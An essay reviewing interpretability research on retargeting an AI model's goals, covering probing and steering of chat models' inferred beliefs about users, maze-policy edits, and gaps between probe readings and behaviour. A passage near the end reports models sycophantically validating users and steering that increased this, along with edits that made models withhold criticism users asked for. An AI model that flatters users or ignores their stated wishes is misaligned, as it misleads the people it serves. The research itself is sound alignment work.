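John Wentworth proposed a general version, "Just Retarget the Search", in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). The aim was to make an AI system pursue what its developers intend. The proposal has three steps:

1. Find the system's internal concept of the intended target, such as "what the user intends".
2. Find the internal process that searches for ways to reach goals.
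3. Set that process to pursue the concept.

This assumes that the system has formed a suitable concept and contains a general search process that will pursue whatever goal it is given. Route-finding software has such a process, since a driver can enter a new destination without changing the rest of the program.

Wentworth concedes that developers would probably have to compose the target from the system's own concepts instead of finding it ready-made, and that they might have to repeat the retargeting throughout training. They would also need experiments to learn which targets a system can express, though Wentworth guesses that "user intention" is easier than "human values". More seriously, someone still has to choose the right target, and Wentworth doesn't think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence. Either assumption could also fail, but Wentworth argues that this would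 probably undermine many rival proposals too.

There are good reasons to doubt that trained models contain a general search. Training rewards efficiency, so it may produce shortcuts that work for one goal but mislead the system when someone changes the goal. One reply is that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance is a useful guide to any target. But a chat model that has learned to suggest lentils whenever the word "vegetarian" appears may have no search to retarget.

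Another objection is that the concept may be too vague. A system learns concepts only as precisely as its training requires, and a vague concept can split into several as the system learns more. "What the user wants" might come to mean what they asked for, what they would enjoy, or what they would choose on reflection, and these differ when a vegetarian craves bacon. Developers could keep adjusting the target during training so that the goal and the concept develop together, but they would need a precise description of the target.

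The proposal has a simpler limitation when the model has inferred the wrong goal. If the search already aims at "what the user wants" but the model wrongly believes the user is vegetarian, the search will still leave out steakhouses, because the mistake is in the belief and not in the aim. To correct the inference, someone has to edit the belief about this user or the narrower goal that follows from it.

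### Moving a goal in a maze

An early experiment on editing a goal used a network with 3.5 million parameters, trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The goal of reaching the corner resembles a false inference, because the training examples fitted both goals equally well.

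In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined 32,768 activations about halfway through the network. These form 128 grids, and in 11 of them high values marked the location of the cheese. Changing a single value in one grid often sent the network to the matching part of the maze.

The researchers measured success by the average probability, per step, of the moves that led directly to the new target. This was 0.647 when they edited one grid and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.647 per step, the network would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move only about 1% of the time, and at 0.695 about 3%, though it could recover from one. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also have tracked it.

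Mini and colleagues also tried to weaken each goal. They calculated how the activations differed with and without cheese, then subtracted that difference as the network ran. This greatly reduced moves towards the cheese, often by making the network act as if the cheese were not there. They calculated a similar difference for the corner, which was the mistaken goal. Adding it made the network more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the network less likely to.

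Two later studies examined models' internal representations in similar grid worlds. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on records of goal-directed behaviour without subgoal labels. Probes predicted the current subgoal with about 30% accuracy in the early layers and about 50% from the middle of the network. This model had to infer goals from behaviour, as an assistant does, but a probe that is wrong about half the time couldn't confirm that the model had dropped a goal.

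*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) recovered the map of a grid from the activations of GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model, and compared the model's moves with that map. This comparison helps distinguish a wrong goal from a wrong belief about the world. For example, an assistant that never suggests the steakhouse next door may believe that the user is vegetarian, or that the steakhouse has closed.

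### Changing a chat model's picture of its user

An early dashboard for Llama 2 Chat 13B displayed the model's estimates of a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and let the user change them. Neplenbroek and colleagues criticize the conversations used to train the probes that read these estimates from the model. A language model wrote the conversations and conveyed users' traits mostly through stereotypes, so the probes could not isolate how stereotypes affect the model's estimates.

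Researchers wrote conversations in which users either stated a trait or said nothing about it, then discussed food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters often drew stereotyped conclusions even when the user had said otherwise. When users stated their gender and then mentioned interests stereotypical of another gender, probes showed Llama 3.1 8B representing the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. Yet the models seldom named the stereotyped group when users asked directly about their own traits. A wrong inference can therefore be present in a model's activations even when it doesn't appear in the model's answer to a direct question.

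The researchers then steered the models, which means adding numbers to their activations while they write. They took the probe's weights for the group the user had stated, multiplied them by a chosen factor and added them at several layers. By the end, the models assigned the stated group the highest probability in more than 77% of conversations, and for many groups in all of them. If the factor was too large, the answer consisted only of the group's name.

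When users had not stated a trait, the researchers steered towards "no information" instead. This generally failed, and the models mentioned the stereotyped group even more often when users asked for advice or stories that depended on the trait. In these experiments, overwriting a belief was easier than retracting it. That is a drawback for corrections such as "those recipes were for a guest", which call for a retraction.

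### When the reading changes but the behaviour does not

A probe's reading is useful for retiring a goal only if it matches what the model acts on. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares probe readings with "revealed beliefs", the beliefs implied by the model's later answers. For example, if a model directs a user to an office in Tokyo to renew a driving licence, its answer implies a belief that the user lives in Japan.

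In one study, copies of Llama 3.1 trained as decoders received the original model's activations and answered questions about its user. In real conversations, the decoder for the 8B model matched the model's revealed belief about the user's gender 73% of the time and the user's actual gender 61% of the time. Asking the model directly gave the actual gender 56% of the time. For the 70B model, the decoder was right 47% of the time, compared with 26% for asking the model an open question. Asking worked better for less sensitive traits, so a question like "Do you still think I'm vegetarian?" may be more useful than these figures suggest.

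Choi and colleagues then adjusted the activations in 20 small steps until the decoder gave a different answer, such as Lebanon instead of Switzerland. When the decoder read only one middle layer, its answer changed but the model's behaviour changed much less. When it read every layer, the behaviour also changed in most cases. Anyone relying on the single-layer decoder would have concluded that the old belief was gone while the model was still acting on it. The test used at most ten examples for each pair of values and measured only how probable the new value became, so it doesn't show whether the rest of the reply was still good.

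A small example shows how a reading and behaviour can come apart. Suppose a probe calculates its reading as the sum of some activations, each multiplied by a weight. If w is the list of weights, the smallest edit that produces a chosen reading is:

new activations = old activations + w × (target reading − current reading) / |w|²

Suppose two activations, A and B, are both 1 when the model represents the user as vegetarian and 0 otherwise. The probe computes 0.8A + 0.2B, which is 1 for a vegetarian. To bring this output to 0, the formula lowers A to −0.18 and B to 0.71. If only B controls which restaurants the model leaves out, the probe's output now matches that of a non-vegetarian, but the restaurant filter is still at 71% of its original strength. The probe was perfectly accurate before the edit because A and B had always changed together.

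*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, tests separately whether a probe can extract a signal and whether editing that signal has the same effect as a real change in the input. *ChainSearch* (2026) found that probes could predict well whether a model would reach the right answer, but warns that the direction a probe finds may not be the best one for steering. Chao and colleagues' attention measurements in STALE could not establish cause either.

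### Goals that the user implies

The belief an assistant needs to give up is usually about what the user wants, rather than about a fact such as the user's age, gender or nationality. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) tested this kind of belief directly. In the test messages, someone shares something they made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either recognition or criticism. The final words are the same in both cases, so only the preceding remark shows which one the person wants.

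Probes identified the user's wish almost perfectly in six open models when the user stated it, even in wordings the probes had not been trained on. They were right 87% to 95% of the time when the context only implied the wish, for instance because the object was a birthday present or was going in a portfolio. A classifier that only counted words was right 65% of the time, so the wording explains only part of the probes' accuracy.

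The models did not always act on what they represented. The table shows how often each model withheld unrequested criticism from users who wanted recognition, before and after Kwon steered it in that direction.

| Model | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 92% |
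| Phi-3.5 mini | 93% | 96% |

Only the first three gains were clearly larger than chance variation. The best layer for reading the goal also differed from the best layer for changing it. In Qwen2.5 3B, a probe was perfectly accurate at layer 24, but steering there barely changed the replies. Steering at layer 28 made all of them respect the user's wish.

The edit had serious side effects when Kwon applied it to users who had asked for blunt criticism. The share who received any fell from 77% to 7% in one of the two smaller Qwen models, from 80% to 12% in the other, and from 68% to 42% in Llama. An assistant given the wrong goal this way could ignore what the user plainly asked for. The edit's effect also faded in longer replies from Qwen2.5 3B.

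Most of the successful steering involved wishes users had stated. In a small test with 23 handwritten messages that only implied a wish for recognition, steering raised the success rate from 62% to 100%. But for another implied goal, whether someone describing a problem wants support or solutions, steering worked no better than random edits of the same size, even though probes could read that goal with 71% to 86% accuracy.

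Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) studied a wrong inference of this kind in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*. When people asked whether they had behaved badly, models often assumed that they wanted validation. The researchers asked the models to score such assumptions from 0 to 1, trained probes on the scores, and used the probes to steer how readily the models affirmed users. Most of the steering worked as the researchers expected, but strengthening the assumption that a user wanted objectivity made the models more sycophantic, so a probe's label doesn't guarantee what steering with it will do.

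### What an edit could add

In all these steering experiments, the researchers knew which goal or trait to write into the model because they had chosen it or written the user's messages. An assistant that doesn't suspect its inference is wrong has no reason to edit it. Once the user has corrected the assistant, ordinary text may work nearly as well as steering. In Kwon's test, an explicit instruction raised Qwen2.5 3B's success rate from 65% to 93%. Steering raised it to 98%, but the difference between the two methods could be due to chance. A vague instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered the success rate to 45%.

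Steering also leaves the conversation unchanged, so the model can infer the wrong goal again as soon as the steering stops. A developer would have to keep steering or remove the text that led to the mistake. Only someone with access to the model's activations can steer it.

Reading the activations may therefore be more useful than rewriting them. After a user says "I'm not vegetarian", a developer could check whether a decoder still finds the old belief. If it does, the assistant could start again from a clean summary of what the user has said. If it doesn't, the belief may still be active somewhere the decoder can't read, so the developer should also ask the assistant for lunch places and check whether it suggests steakhouses again.
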